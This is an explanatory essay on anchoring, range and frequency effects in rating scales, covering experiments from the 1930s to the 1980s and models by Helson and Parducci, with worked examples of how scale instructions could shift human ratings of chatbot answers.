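# Anchoring and range effects in rating scales, and what they mean for human ratings of AI outputs

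## Rating scales and the anchors that fix their ends

A rating scale is an ordered set of numbers or labels that a person uses to record how much of some quality a thing has, such as how heavy a weight feels, how pleasant a smell is, or how useful an answer is. Psychologists have studied these scales for about a century, opinion surveys depend on them, and AI companies pay people to use them to rate their systems' outputs. Many scales describe only the two end numbers, such as 1 for "very poor" and 7 for "excellent", so the rater has to work out what the numbers between them mean. Her idea of what an end stands for is an anchor, a reference point that she ties to a place on the scale. If the anchor changes, her ratings change too, even for things that have stayed the same.

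Suppose someone reads four answers that a chatbot gave to the same question and rates their quality from 1 to 7. Nobody has told her what a 7 means. She gives the worst answer a 1, the best a 7, and the two in between a 3 and a 5. A week later she rates the same four answers again, this time with one extra line of instruction: 7 means the best answer imaginable. None of the four comes close to that, so she now gives 1, 2, 3 and 4. Her opinion of the answers is what it was a week ago. Her average, though, has dropped from 4 to 2.5, and anyone who saw only the two sets of numbers might well conclude that the chatbot had got worse. (The rater is made up, but experiments going back to the 1930s bear the pattern out.)

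### What the rater thinks and what she writes down

Each number she gives depends on a latent value and a response rule. The latent value is how good the answer seems to her, and the response rule is how she turns that impression into a number.

*Scaling of Ratings* (Brown and Daniel, 1990), a guide to analysing ratings written for the US Forest Service, makes the same distinction. It separates the perceived value of a thing (in their work, usually a forest scene) from the rater's criterion scale, meaning how beautiful a scene has to seem before it earns a 6 or a 7. The Sociometric Research Foundation's *Variation in Response Functions* calls the criterion scale a "response function", and Unkelbach (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, calls it a "transformation function". Unkelbach adds that judges don't start a series with this function settled, because they don't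 yet know what range of quality to expect and have to work it out as they go. That may be part of why a single line of instruction can affect ratings so much, since it tells raters something they would otherwise have to guess.

### The simplest response rule

The simplest rule is a straight line. Call the latent value *s*, and let *low* and *high* be the latent values that the rater ties to 1 and to 7. Then

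rating = 1 + 6 × (*s* − *low*) / (*high* − *low*)

The fraction is the item's position in the rater's range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Multiplying it by 6 spreads it over the six steps between 1 and 7, and adding 1 makes the lowest rating 1 rather than 0.

Masin and Busetto (2010), in *Tests of rating models*, give the general version, for any two end numbers. They derive it from a model by the psychologist Norman Anderson in which a rating is a weighted average of the two end numbers, and the weights depend on how much the item resembles each anchor. On a 1-to-7 scale, an item a third of the way up the range gives 1 a weight of two-thirds and 7 a weight of one-third, so its rating is 3, the same as in the straight-line formula.

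The table applies the rule to the four answers, with assumed latent values of 2, 4, 6 and 8. In the first session the rater had only these four to go on, so her range ran from 2 to 8. The new instruction moved the top of the range to 14, where she places the best answer she can imagine. The last column shows what would have happened if the instruction had instead tied 1 to a dreadful answer, with a latent value of −4, and left the top at 8.

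| Latent value | Range 2 to 8 | Range 2 to 14 | Range −4 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 2.5 | 5.5 |

With the top at 14, the four answers keep their order, but the differences between their ratings are halved. The range has doubled from 6 latent units to 12, so each latent unit now corresponds to half a rating point instead of a whole one. The drop is also uneven. The worst answer's rating stays the same because the bottom anchor hasn't moved, while the best answer's rating falls by three points. A very bad example at the other end compresses the ratings just as much, but toward the top of the scale, and raises the average.

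The latent numbers have no natural unit or zero. Doubling all of them, including the anchors, would leave every rating unchanged, because a rating depends only on where the item sits between the two ends. Masin and Busetto illustrate this with lines of 1, 2 and 3 centimetres. If the shortest is called 1 and the longest 100, the middle line gets about 50. If the longest is then replaced by a 2-metre line, which is called 100 instead, the 2-centimetre line gets about 1.5, even though its length hasn't changed.

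On real scales, raters usually have to give whole numbers, so a stretched scale can lose distinctions. Two answers with latent values of 4 and 4.8 come out at 3 and 3.8 on the narrow range, which round to 3 and 4. On the wide range they come out at 2 and 2.4, which both round to 2. Rounding can't put the worse answer ahead of the better one, but it can make them tie. Real scales also stop at their ends. If a fifth answer has a latent value of 10, the formula gives it a 9 on the narrow range, but the rater can write nothing higher than 7, so it ties with an answer that she likes less. On the wide range, the fifth answer gets 5 and the other gets 4. A remote anchor therefore blurs some fine distinctions among ordinary items but leaves room to rate exceptional ones higher.

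Masin and Busetto call the straight-line rule the ideal case, in which ratings depend only on the item and the two anchors, and they report that actual ratings depart from it. Brown and Daniel note that raters are free to use categories of unequal width, for instance wider ones toward the ends. The rule also leaves out how many other good or bad items are in the set, which affects ratings too. It is still the right place to start, because it shows how much ratings can change when only the ends of the scale move.

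The example also shows that we cannot tell from ratings alone whether a rater's opinion of the answers has changed or only their use of the scale. The second set of ratings, 1, 2, 3 and 4, came from latent values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a range of 2 to 14. Latent values of 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the old range of 2 to 8 would produce the same ratings. In that case the rater does think less of three of the answers, perhaps because thinking about a perfect answer made them seem worse. Mellers and Birnbaum (1982), in *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment*, describe the general problem. They treat a judgment as two functions, one that turns a physical stimulus into a subjective value and another that turns that value into a response. They argue that when people rate items one at a time, a change in one function cannot be separated from a change in the other. Much of the later dispute about anchors is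 about ways around this problem.

### More than one rater

Two raters can also use different anchors from each other, even when no one instructs them to. Brown and Daniel give an example in which two people see three scenes in exactly the same way, but one rates them 4, 7 and 10 and the other rates them 2, 4 and 6. Multiplying the second person's ratings by 1.5 and adding 1 gives the first person's ratings, so the two appear to disagree only because they use different rules to turn what they see into numbers.

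Differences in raters' ranges do least harm when everyone rates every item. If the raters agree about the items and each follows a straight-line rule, averaging keeps the items in the right order. If they disagree, the rater with the narrower range has more influence on the average, because the same difference between items produces a larger gap in her ratings. When different people rate different items, the order can be wrong even if the raters agree. For example, a rater whose range is 2 to 8 might give an answer with a latent value of 5 a rating of 4, while a rater whose range is 2 to 14 gives a better answer, with a latent value of 6, a rating of 3. The worse answer then has the higher score. Mellers and Birnbaum conclude more generally that ratings from different contexts need not even put things in the right order.

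An average rating depends on both what people thought of the items and where each person put the ends of the scale, so a change in instructions or raters can look like a change in quality. Both factors also affect the scores of a reward model, which developers train to predict human ratings and then use to train another model.

### Extension, contrast and assimilation

The vocabulary of this field trips people up, mostly because some of the words describe the scale and others describe the ratings.

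When a distant anchor stretches the top of a seven-point scale, the scale covers a wider range of latent values. Each category gets wider, so the ratings of a fixed set of items crowd together. If the range doubles, items that used to span six steps now span only three. This stretching is called scale extension. The resulting movement of the ratings away from the anchor is called contrast. In the example, the anchor sits at 7 and the ratings of the answers move down toward 1. Scale extension and contrast describe the same event, because stretching the scale toward the anchor is what moves the ratings away from it.

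Sherif, Taub and Hovland (1958), in *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, describe a scale under the influence of a remote anchor as "constricted". They are referring to the band of categories that the original items occupy, which in the example shrinks from 1–7 to 1–4. The scale is still extended in the sense that it covers a wider span of latent values.

Extension and contrast can also each occur without the other. If both ends move outward, from 2 and 8 to −1 and 11, the four answers get 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, which are closer together than before but still average 4. If both ends instead move up by one unit, to 3 and 9, the answers that used to get 3, 5 and 7 each drop a point, to 2, 4 and 6, without getting closer together. When a report describes "contrast", it therefore helps to check whether the ratings shifted, moved closer together, or did both.

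Assimilation is the reverse of contrast: ratings move toward the anchor. The straight-line rule can produce this as well. A rater might at first leave room at the top for answers better than any she has seen, so that her range runs from 2 to 10 and she rates the four answers 1, 2.5, 4 and 5.5. If she is then told to call the best of the four a 7, the top of her range drops from 10 to 8, and her ratings rise to 1, 3, 5 and 7, toward the anchor. On this account, ratings move away from an anchor that lies beyond the end of the range the rater was already using, and toward one that lies short of that end. The example doesn't show whether assimilation in people actually happens this way.

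"Contrast" is also ambiguous because it can refer to a change in experience or only to a change in how people use the response scale. Brewer and Chapman (2003), in *Contrast Effects in Judgments of Health Hazards*, illustrate the word with a passenger who gets off a hot, stuffy bus and finds a warm day cool. The passenger's experience has changed, and with it the latent value. Brewer and Chapman also describe an explanation in which an extreme anchor occupies one end of the response scale and pushes ratings of moderate items toward the other end, which requires no change in experience.

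### Three things that go by the name of anchoring

The rater in the opening example received an end-anchoring instruction, which states what the top or bottom of the scale stands for. The thing it describes may never appear. King (1963), in *A Systematic Study of End Anchoring*, a thesis that classifies the kinds of anchoring known at the time, lists this as a separate kind. Its weakness is that nobody can see where the rater places the thing she has been asked to imagine. The Sociometric Research Foundation recommends wording such as "best possible" over "good", arguing that people differ about how good "good" is, whereas the best possible is the same point for everybody. "Best possible" is surely less ambiguous, but someone with a livelier imagination might place the best imaginable answer at 20 instead of 14, and she would then give the best of the four answers a 3.

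Raters actually encounter an added extreme item, such as a very heavy weight or a brilliant answer. The experimenter either includes it in the set or presents it beside each item for comparison. King calls this supplied anchoring. It can move the end of the range just as an instruction can, with the advantage that the experimenter knows exactly what the anchor was. If the extreme item is one of those to be rated, however, it changes the make-up of the set as well as the range.

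Numerical anchoring is a different sense of the term, and the one most people know from popular psychology books. The anchor is a number that a person considers before making an estimate, and the estimate moves toward it. *Anchoring without scale distortion* defines it as "assimilation of a judgment toward a previously considered value". People typically estimate a height, a price or a head count, and nobody has told them what the ends of the scale mean.

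*Connecting the dots* (Imhoff and Barker, 2023) illustrates the difference between contrast and anchoring with a police officer who has to estimate the size of a protest while a counter-protest is going on nearby. If the officer can see that the counter-protest is enormous, the protest looks small beside it and the estimate goes down, which is contrast. If the officer only hears from a colleague that the counter-protest has 150,000 people, the estimate goes up toward that number, which is anchoring.

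One explanation of the second case, scale distortion, attributes the effect to the response rule. Next to 150,000, 4,000 sounds tiny, so an officer who thinks the protest is fairly big gives a larger number. The officer's impression of the crowd stays the same, and only the use of numbers changes.

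## 1936 to 1943: instructions that tie one end of the scale to an extreme

The first anchoring experiments grew out of a change in how psychologists measured sensation. The usual method had been to pair each item with a fixed standard and ask which of the two was, say, heavier or louder. In 1928 Wever and Zener dropped the standard. They gave people weights one at a time and asked for a category, such as "light" or "heavy", after each lift. Nobody told people what counted as heavy, but after a few rounds they had formed their own scale from the weights and sorted them much as they would have with a standard.

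Wever and Zener then switched without warning from a light set to a heavy one. For the next 20 or 25 lifts, people called most of the weights heavy. After that their judgments spread out again to fit the new set. Sherif and Cantril, in *The Psychology of 'Attitudes'*, a survey from 1945 that describes most of the early work on anchors, complain about the name psychologists gave to such ratings. They called them "absolute" judgments because no standard came with the item, when the results showed that each judgment depended on the items before it. (One researcher, Cohen, ended up with the title "The Relativity of Absolute Judgments".)

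If people tie their scale to the items they have encountered, an experimenter might be able to get them to tie it to something else just by telling them to. The psychologist John Volkmann tried this in 1936.

### Volkmann: a line that nobody saw

Volkmann showed people sloping lines one at a time and asked them to categorize each slant. At first they did so freely. Then, as King recounts, Volkmann told them to call the horizontal a "1", though no horizontal line appeared. According to Sherif and Cantril, the scale shifted toward the horizontal and stretched "considerably" in that direction. Volkmann published the work as a two-page abstract, and neither King nor Sherif and Cantril give the number of raters or the size of the shift.

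Suppose five lines slope at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 degrees, and the scale has five categories. With no instruction about the ends of the scale, a rater calls them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If she is told to call a horizontal line 1, her range runs from 0 to 60 degrees, and the straight-line rule gives 2.3, 3, 3.7, 4.3 and 5, or 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 in whole numbers. Extending the range down to the horizontal therefore raises the ratings, and the lines at 40 and 50 degrees, which she used to tell apart, now share a category.

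The horizontal was a convenient anchor. King counts it and the vertical as natural anchors, which fix a category regardless of the items or the instructions. Onley and Volkmann found signs of this in 1958, when they asked people to set two lines at right angles with nothing horizontal or vertical in view. The settings varied more as the reference line tilted further. So when Volkmann told his raters to call the horizontal 1, they could all picture the same slant quite precisely. An instruction such as "7 means the best answer imaginable" doesn't give raters a shared, precise reference like this.

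Volkmann's second experiment addresses part of this worry. Sherif and Cantril report that the raters chose a value themselves and held it in mind, and that this also shifted the scale appreciably. The anchor therefore didn't have to be a slant that everybody knows, though an experimenter using this method has to trust the raters to keep the chosen value in mind.

King's own experiment helps explain why some end points anchor a scale better than others. King made 37 slides, each with 36 dots, running from all blue to all green in steps of one dot. Seventy students each saw eleven neighbouring slides and rated their blueness or greenness from 0 to 10. Errors depended most clearly on a slide's place in the set when the set ended in a slide of a single colour. The pattern weakened as the end slide became harder to recognise, and it disappeared in the set from the middle of the series, where every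 slide was a mixture. King concluded that an item at the end of a series becomes an anchor only if people can easily pick it out and connect it with a category.

That fits Volkmann's result, since a horizontal line is easy to recognise. But King counted errors in placing slides the students actually saw, with only ten students per set. The experiment doesn't show how far an easily recognised anchor would move the ratings of other items, or whether an imagined anchor has to be equally distinct.

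### Hunt and Volkmann: the pleasantness of colours

Hunt and Volkmann (1937), in *The Anchoring of an Affective Scale*, extended the study of anchoring from the slant of lines to the pleasantness of colours. An experimenter can check a slant with a protractor but has no comparable way to check how pleasant a colour is. Anchoring might also seem less likely with colours, because a person could be expected to report a feeling directly, without reference to a scale that someone else can change.

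Brewer and Chapman place Hunt and Volkmann's paper among the first demonstrations of contrast, in which ratings move away from the anchor. Sherif and Cantril group it with studies by Beebe-Center and by Cohen, and conclude from all of them that judgments of feeling work in essentially the same way as other judgments. Neither pair states which end of the scale Hunt and Volkmann anchored or how far the ratings moved, so their accounts support only claims about the direction of the effect and the kind of judgment it affects.

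Hunt returned to the subject in 1941. According to Perloe's *Status and the judgment of occupational prestige* (1961), Hunt asked people to imagine the most extreme stimulus they could think of on the dimension they were judging, and this imagined anchor had the same effect as one the experimenter supplied.

Hunt's instruction is close to the modern wording "best imaginable". It goes further than Volkmann's horizontal because each rater has to imagine her own extreme, so "the same effect" is best read as describing the direction of the shift. To show that an imagined anchor is as strong as a real one, Hunt would have needed to know that the two were equally far from the items.

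A lower rating for a blue might again mean either that the blue had become less pleasant or only that the scale had stretched. Asking people to compare the blue with something that isn't on the scale, such as a musical chord, could show which. If the blue has become less pleasant, people should start to prefer some chords they used to like less than the blue, whereas a stretched scale alone should leave their preferences unchanged. Neither Brewer and Chapman nor Sherif and Cantril report such a test by Hunt and Volkmann.

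### Rogers: an anchor before every item

Sherif and Cantril describe two experiments from 1941 in which Rogers used a physical item as the anchor. People judged slanted lines in one experiment and lifted weights in the other. In the first sessions they judged the items one at a time without an anchor. In later sessions Rogers presented the anchor just before every item, so they encountered it as often as all the other items combined. He told them that the anchor belonged in the top category. It at first matched the highest item in the set, and Rogers then moved it further above the set from session to session, keeping it constant within each one.

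As the anchor moved up, the scale expanded, but only to a certain point. In a few cases, Rogers placed the anchor inside the upper part of the set, and the scale shrank. Results were similar for lines and weights. Researchers later studied how an anchor's effect changes with distance as a separate topic.

The shrinking is easiest to see with actual weights. Sherif and colleagues modelled their 1958 experiment on Rogers's, using weights from 55 to 141 grams and a scale from 1 to 6. If a rater had to call a 125-gram weight 6, the 141-gram weight would also have to be a 6, because the scale has no higher number. The other five categories would then cover a smaller range of weights, and each could be narrower. Telling raters to imagine something extreme is unlikely to have this effect.

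Rogers gained control over the anchor, but lifting a heavy weight immediately before a light one may change how the light one feels. Long had found a similar effect with sounds. Under certain conditions, listeners judged a weak sound that followed a strong one to be weaker than it was. Long thought that psychologists would need to know more about when this happens before they could explain it. Rogers's raters lifted a heavy weight before every judgment, so their ratings might have changed because of the label "top category", the lifting, or both. Volkmann's experiment is recorded in less detail, but it avoids this problem because the anchor line was never shown, so the raters' eyes could not adapt to it.

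Rogers's results are also hard to interpret because he moved the anchor progressively further away, so raters had the most practice, and were perhaps tired of the task, when they reached the most distant anchors. Any change that came with practice would look like an effect of distance. Sherif and colleagues largely avoided this problem by presenting their anchors in a haphazard order. They also note that Rogers had not published his data in a form they could use for their own analysis, so their experiment takes the place of a reanalysis of his.

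### McGarvey: occupations and behaviour

Two years later McGarvey asked whether the same thing happens when people judge words. Her review of earlier work drew a parallel between judgments of feeling and judgments of weight, pitch and slant. Her own two experiments used items such as "carpenter" and "judge", which have no physical intensity to measure and don't differ in the effort they take to read, as heavy and light weights do in the effort they take to lift.

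Sherif and Cantril describe the first experiment in the second part of their survey. People rated the social prestige of occupations on a graphic scale, a printed line on which the rater marks a position. They first rated all the occupations freely. In further sessions, McGarvey used a particular occupation to define either the top or the bottom category. In the second experiment, people read short descriptions of social behaviour and rated how desirable each was, again with anchors at one end or the other.

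McGarvey concluded that the scale extended upward or downward toward the anchor. She divided this change into a shift of the scale relative to the items and "a widening of the categories of response". She regarded both as in complete agreement with the results for physical stimuli.

The widening of McGarvey's categories is the more informative result because it suggests that the scale stretched rather than slid. A change in the average could come from either. For example, three occupations at 20, 50 and 80 on a line from 0 to 100 might move to 16, 40 and 64 if the scale stretched, or to 10, 40 and 70 if it slid. The average falls from 50 to 40 either way, but the gaps between occupations narrow only if the scale stretches.

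If one survey gives no example of the top category and a later one gives "Supreme Court judge", teachers may well score lower in the later survey, and the gap between teachers and bus drivers may be smaller too. A reader who took the results at face value would conclude that teaching had lost prestige and that society had become a little more equal, even if neither had happened.

McGarvey's anchors also differed from those of her predecessors in that all her raters read the same occupation and so had the same thing in mind. Hunt could not be sure of that with an imagined extreme. But naming an occupation does not settle how much prestige each rater attaches to it. A rater who thought highly of the anchor would stretch her scale further than one who thought it only slightly better than the rest.

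Brewer and Chapman consider McGarvey's experiments the first on contrast in social judgment, and they credit a 1978 study with repeating her result using more careful methods. Perloe also cites McGarvey as evidence that anchors affect ratings of verbal items as they do ratings of physical ones.

### Did the raters simply do as they were told?

An obvious objection to all these experiments is that the participants were only following instructions. If an experimenter tells people to call the horizontal 1 and they then stop calling other lines 1, it would be odd to call that a discovery about judgment.

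But people can follow the instruction in more than one way. Before the rater heard about the horizontal, she called the five lines 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The smallest change that keeps category 1 free for the horizontal is to move the 20-degree line from 1 to 2, which gives 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If she instead spreads the lines evenly over the new range, she gets 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. The 30-degree and 40-degree lines then move up as well, even though the instruction mentions only the bottom category. McGarvey found that the categories of response widened, which suggests that people do something closer to the second and treat a remark about one end of the scale as information about all of it.

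This is still a form of compliance, and a reasonable one. A rater told that 1 means horizontal may well assume that the experimenter wants the numbers in between spaced to match. Whether she is complying matters a great deal to anyone who wants to claim that the instruction changed how the lines looked, but hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether a changed instruction will change the ratings.

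Some evidence comes from anchors that nobody imposed. Perloe describes a 1948 study in which Tresselt had weight lifters, watchmakers and students judge the same weights. The weight lifters initially judged them to be lighter than the other two groups did, presumably because they were used to heavier things. They can't have been obeying an instruction about the end of the scale, but the weights might really have felt lighter to them because their arms were stronger. Perloe mentions the difference only for their initial judgments. If it faded as the lifters got to know the set, strength is a poor explanation, because they would have been about as strong at the end of the session as at the start.

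Sherif had meanwhile found that people's estimates can stay influenced after the source of the influence is gone. His experiments used a point of light in a dark room, which seems to drift even though it is still. Seven people each estimated how far it moved while sitting with a partner who was secretly keeping to a range Sherif had prescribed. Their estimates moved toward the partner's. The next day they judged alone, and most of them came even closer to the prescribed range, so mere politeness toward the partner is an unlikely explanation. Five of the seven wrote afterwards that the partner had not influenced them. However, the light gave people nothing definite to judge, so estimates of a line with a visible slope are probably less open to this kind of influence.

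A related experiment by Asch and Wright suggests the opposite. They gave people conflicting instructions about how far the light would move, then had them judge it in pairs. The two partners' numbers remained different. When Asch and Wright questioned them, half of the participants had not realised that they disagreed with their partners. They thought the 3 that one person added, or left out, was a way to tell the two of them apart in the dark. Sherif and Cantril comment that the disagreement was statistical and not psychological. This is a rare case in which people explained that their numbers differed for reasons unrelated to what they saw, and McGarvey's ratings could in principle have moved for a similar reason.

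### The same raters, again and again

Volkmann, Rogers and McGarvey all had people rate first without an anchor and then with one. Comparing each rater's two sets of ratings removes differences between people from the comparison. But the raters had already done the task once when they gave the second set, and may have become quicker, more careful or more bored.

McGarvey's design helps separate the effect of the anchor from the effect of boredom. She anchored the top of the scale in some sessions and the bottom in others, and she found that the scale extended toward whichever end she had anchored. Boredom might push ratings up or down, but there is no reason to expect its direction to change with the anchor. An experiment that anchors only the top lacks such a check unless a second group rates everything twice without an anchor.

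Habit is a different problem, and it probably makes the measured shift too small. In Sherif's experiments with the light, people who had formed a scale of their own tended to keep to it in later sessions within a week. Wever and Zener's participants needed 20 or more lifts to get used to a heavier set of weights. If the free session has a similar lasting influence, the first anchored ratings will lie between the old scale and the new one.

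Experience may cancel an anchor's effect. Chapman and Volkmann asked people to predict how well they would do at a task, and found that telling them about other people's standards changed their predictions. Once people had considerable experience of the task, new standards no longer changed their predictions. Predicting one's own score is different from rating a colour, and these people could compare their predictions with their past results. McGarvey's raters could not check their ratings against an occupation's true prestige, which may be why a previous round of ratings did not prevent the anchor from affecting them.

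Sherif and Cantril don't report how many raters took part in the experiments by Volkmann, Rogers or McGarvey. Laboratories of the period often relied on a few people who each made many judgments. Even in 1958, Sherif and colleagues based their main experiment on six male students, who each made 300 judgments in each of ten sessions. People could continue only if they had placed at least half of the weights correctly in the first session, which excluded two. With 3,000 judgments from each student, the experiment shows in detail how those six used the scale, but it is much weaker evidence of how strongly people in general respond to an anchor or how much their responses differ.

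### One pattern for lines, colours and occupations

Sherif and Cantril concluded from this work that perception and judgment always take place within a frame of reference, and that the same psychological principles govern slanted lines and social attitudes. Their everyday example is a ten-storey building, which looks disproportionately tall to someone from a remote farming district and small to someone who grew up in New York. This example is about how the building looks, whereas the experiments recorded which category people chose.

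The pattern recurs with very different materials, which is good evidence that it is general but weaker evidence that anchors change perception. Slants, colours and occupations give raters very different impressions, but in each case the rater's last step is to fit the impression to a set of ordered categories. If anchors act on that step, the results should look alike whatever the material, and they did. The results might also look alike because all perception depends on comparison, which is how Sherif and Cantril understood them.

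Rogers recognized that the frame of reference is "inaccessible except in terms of overt responses which it governs". His raters responded with category numbers, which alone couldn't show whether an anchor had changed their judgments or only the language they used to express them. Psychologists would argue over this question for decades.

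## 1941 to 1986: how distance, range and frequency shape ratings

Researchers could use category numbers to study how an anchor's effect depends on its distance from the items, but not to tell whether the anchor had changed a feeling or only its label. Rogers had moved his anchors outward step by step in 1941, and Sherif and colleagues returned to the problem in 1958 because they were studying persuasion. Someone who expects peaceful atomic power in 5 years, and then hears that experts think it will take at least 10, may revise the estimate to 6 or 7. But a message far from a person's own view sometimes makes her hold that view more firmly, which researchers called the boomerang effect. Sherif and colleagues thought that both reactions might come from the way people judge anything, with ratings moving toward a nearby reference point and away from a remote one. They could check this simply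 with weights, because an experimenter can set the distance in grams.

### Nine anchors from 141 to 347 grams

Six male students lifted and rated weights of 55, 75, 93, 109, 125 and 141 grams, which were hidden behind a board. In the first session, each student lifted one weight at a time and rated it from 1 (lightest) to 6 (heaviest). In the other nine sessions, he lifted weights in pairs. The experimenter told him to treat the first weight in each pair as a 6 and rate only the second. The first weight, the anchor, stayed the same throughout a session. The anchors for the nine sessions were 141, 168, 193, 219, 244, 267, 288, 312 and 347 grams, used in haphazard order. Students did at most one session a day and rested for five to ten minutes between blocks of 50 judgments.

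With no anchor, the students used the six categories about equally often. With the 141-gram anchor, which matched the heaviest item, their ratings moved up toward 6. With more distant anchors, their ratings moved down and fell into fewer categories. All six students showed this pattern, with only minor variation.

The straight-line rule suggests how strong the crowding could be. If 55 grams is a 1 and 347 grams is a 6, and felt heaviness rises in step with weight, then the six original weights should get ratings between 1 and about 2.5. The rise with the 141-gram anchor is surprising because the anchor was no heavier than an item the students were already rating, and most of them presumably knew fairly well by then what a 6 felt like.

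The main experiment had no anchor just outside the set. The nearest heavier anchor, at 168 grams, was 27 grams above the heaviest item, while the heaviest items differed from their neighbours by only 16 grams. Sherif and colleagues had predicted that anchors slightly beyond the end would also produce assimilation, and they tested this better in two small follow-ups with light anchors.

B. Jack White ran the first follow-up with four people, who rated weights from 75 to 141 grams after lifting an anchor of 75, 71, 67, 43 or 35 grams. Ratings moved toward the 75-gram and 71-gram anchors and away from the more distant ones, though the contrast was weaker than with heavy anchors. William Hood ran the second with three people and weights from 97 to 169 grams. Sherif and colleagues thought assimilation "quite likely" with anchors of 97 and 89 grams and found contrast with the more distant anchors.

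The zone of assimilation exists at both ends of the scale, but it is narrow. An anchor 4 grams below White's lightest weight still drew ratings toward it, and Hood's data suggest the same for one 8 grams below. Sherif and colleagues expected the zone to be wider when the items span a wider range, such as 400 to 800 grams rather than 500 to 700, but they did not test this. The follow-ups had only seven people, so the zone's width is much less certain than its existence.

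Allen Parducci and Louise Marshall found assimilation with lifted weights again in 1962. Ward and Lockhead (1970), in *Sequential Effects and Memory in Category Judgments*, describe the method as broadly the same, with a labelled anchor on every other trial and an unlabelled weight to judge after it. Holland and Lockhead (1968), in *Sequential effects in absolute judgments of loudness*, had written that Parducci and Marshall's raters were told the right answer after each judgment, but Ward and Lockhead write that they were not. This matters because raters who hear only the anchor's label cannot correct their scales after each judgment, as raters who are told the right answer can.

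### Helson: the average of everything so far

Harry Helson, an American psychologist, had by then developed a theory in which the ends of the scale have no special role. Each person has an adaptation level, the latent value that seems to her neither high nor low, and she rates an item by how far it lies above or below that level. Masin and Busetto write the theory as

rating = *u* × (*s* − *A*)

where *s* is the item's latent value, *A* is the adaptation level and *u* is a constant. A rating of 0 means neutral here. On a 1-to-7 scale the middle category is 4, so one adds 4 to the result.

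Psychologists have defined *A* in several ways, most prominently as a weighted geometric mean of the item itself, the other items and anchors around it, and those the person remembers. The geometric mean of two values is the square root of their product. For 50 and 200 grams it is 100 grams, whereas the ordinary average is 125. A single very heavy weight raises the geometric mean less than it raises the ordinary average.

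The geometric mean of the six weights in the 1958 experiment is about 95 grams. The anchor made up half of all lifts in the later sessions. If it counts for half of the mean, and lifts from before that day are ignored, the adaptation level rises to 116 grams with the 141-gram anchor and to 182 grams with the 347-gram anchor. At 182 grams, all six original weights are lighter than neutral, so the theory predicts contrast with the remote anchor, and the students' ratings did fall. But the theory also predicts that ratings would fall with the 141-gram anchor, and they rose.

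The part about past experience has better support. It would explain why Tresselt's weight lifters at first judged the same weights to be lighter than watchmakers did. Ward and Lockhead found a similar effect from one day to the next. Their listeners rated ten loudness levels, one decibel apart, with the numbers 1 to 10. After four days of 500 judgments each, Ward and Lockhead made all the tones 5 decibels louder without telling the listeners. Three listeners saw the correct number after each response and three did not. Compared with the correct answers, the average rating rose from the day before by about half a category without this feedback and about a quarter of a category with it. It fell in both groups when the tones became quieter again.

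A listener who kept exactly to the previous day's scale would have called more than half of the new tones 10, and her average would have been 3.5 categories too high. The actual difference was only half a category, so people seem to have rebuilt most of their scale around the new tones, even without feedback, and carried over a little of the old one.

### Parducci: the ends and the ranks

John Volkmann had taken nearly the opposite position to Helson's. According to King, Volkmann held in 1951 that the end items control the scale and the middle items do not. In one of Volkmann's experiments, people rated triangles by area, with the smallest as 1 and the largest as 7, and made most of their errors in the middle. Volkmann's view is essentially the straight-line rule, and it implies that replacing the middle items should not change a rating as long as the end items stay the same.

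Parducci's range-frequency model, from 1965, keeps the ends and adds the ranks. A judgment *J*, from 0 at the bottom of the scale to 1 at the top, is a compromise between two numbers:

*J* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*

*R* is the item's place in the range, (*s* − *low*) / (*high* − *low*), the same fraction as in the straight-line rule. *F* is its rank, expressed as the share of the other items below it. The weight *w* sets how much the range counts, from *w* = 1, where only the ends matter, as Volkmann thought, to *w* = 0, where only the ranks matter. With *w* = 0, a rater would put equal numbers of items in each category, however bunched they were. On a 1-to-7 scale the rating is 1 + 6*J*.

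The table shows one answer with a latent value of 5 in two sets of seven answers. Both sets run from 2 to 8, but the other answers are mostly weak in one set and mostly strong in the other. The weight *w* is one half.

| | Mostly weak answers | Mostly strong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Latent values | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, **5**, 8 | 2, **5**, 6, 6.5, 7, 7.5, 8 |
| *R* of the 5 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| *F* of the 5 | 5/6 | 1/6 |
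| *J* | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Rating | 5 | 3 |

A frequency effect lowers the same answer's rating by two points on a seven-point scale, even though neither end of the range has moved. An instruction that fixes both ends of the scale would therefore not remove the effect.

Adaptation-level theory gives the same two ratings. The average latent value is 4 in the first set and 6 in the second, so the answer is one unit above neutral in the first set and one unit below it in the second. (This assumes an equally weighted average and a *u* of one category per unit.) Tests that use sets like these therefore can't distinguish between the theories.

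### Telling the two theories apart

One way to distinguish Helson's theory from the range-frequency model is to keep the average the same and change the ranks. The sets 2, 3.5, 4, 4.5, 5, 8, 8 and 2, 2, 5, 5.5, 6, 6.5, 8 both have an average of 5, so in Helson's theory the answer at 5 gets the neutral rating of 4 in each. In the range-frequency model, it gets 4.5 in the first set, where four of the six other answers are worse, and 3.5 in the second, where only two are.

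The theories also predict different effects of a remote anchor on the gaps between ratings. The next table uses the four answers from the start, with latent values of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and adds a brilliant fifth answer with a latent value of 14.

| Latent value | No fifth answer, either theory | With the fifth answer, Helson | With the fifth answer, range only | With the fifth answer, range and frequency |
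|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 6 | 5 | 3.2 | 3 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 7 | 5.2 | 4 | 4.75 |

In Helson's theory, the ratings all fall by the same amount and stay two points apart. The rater can't write −0.8 for the lowest, so she would presumably write 1, but the other three should still be two points apart. If the range matters, the ratings also move closer together. McGarvey had already reported in 1943 that categories widen, which fits a theory that includes the range better than one that uses only an average.

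Masin and Busetto describe a much later experiment by Dai Prà that tested this with lines. People rated lines of 12.5 to 44.5 centimetres from 1 to 100. Before each line, they saw a short anchor line to be called 1 and a long one to be called 100. Dai Prà used four pairs of anchors, from 9.3 and 55 centimetres out to 3.3 and 83.5. By the straight-line rule, each extra centimetre should add about 2.2 points with the closest pair and 1.2 with the most distant. The slopes, or points added per centimetre, did differ, mostly because of the distance between the anchors. Masin and Busetto reject Helson's theory because of this result, since a change in the adaptation level can't change the slope.

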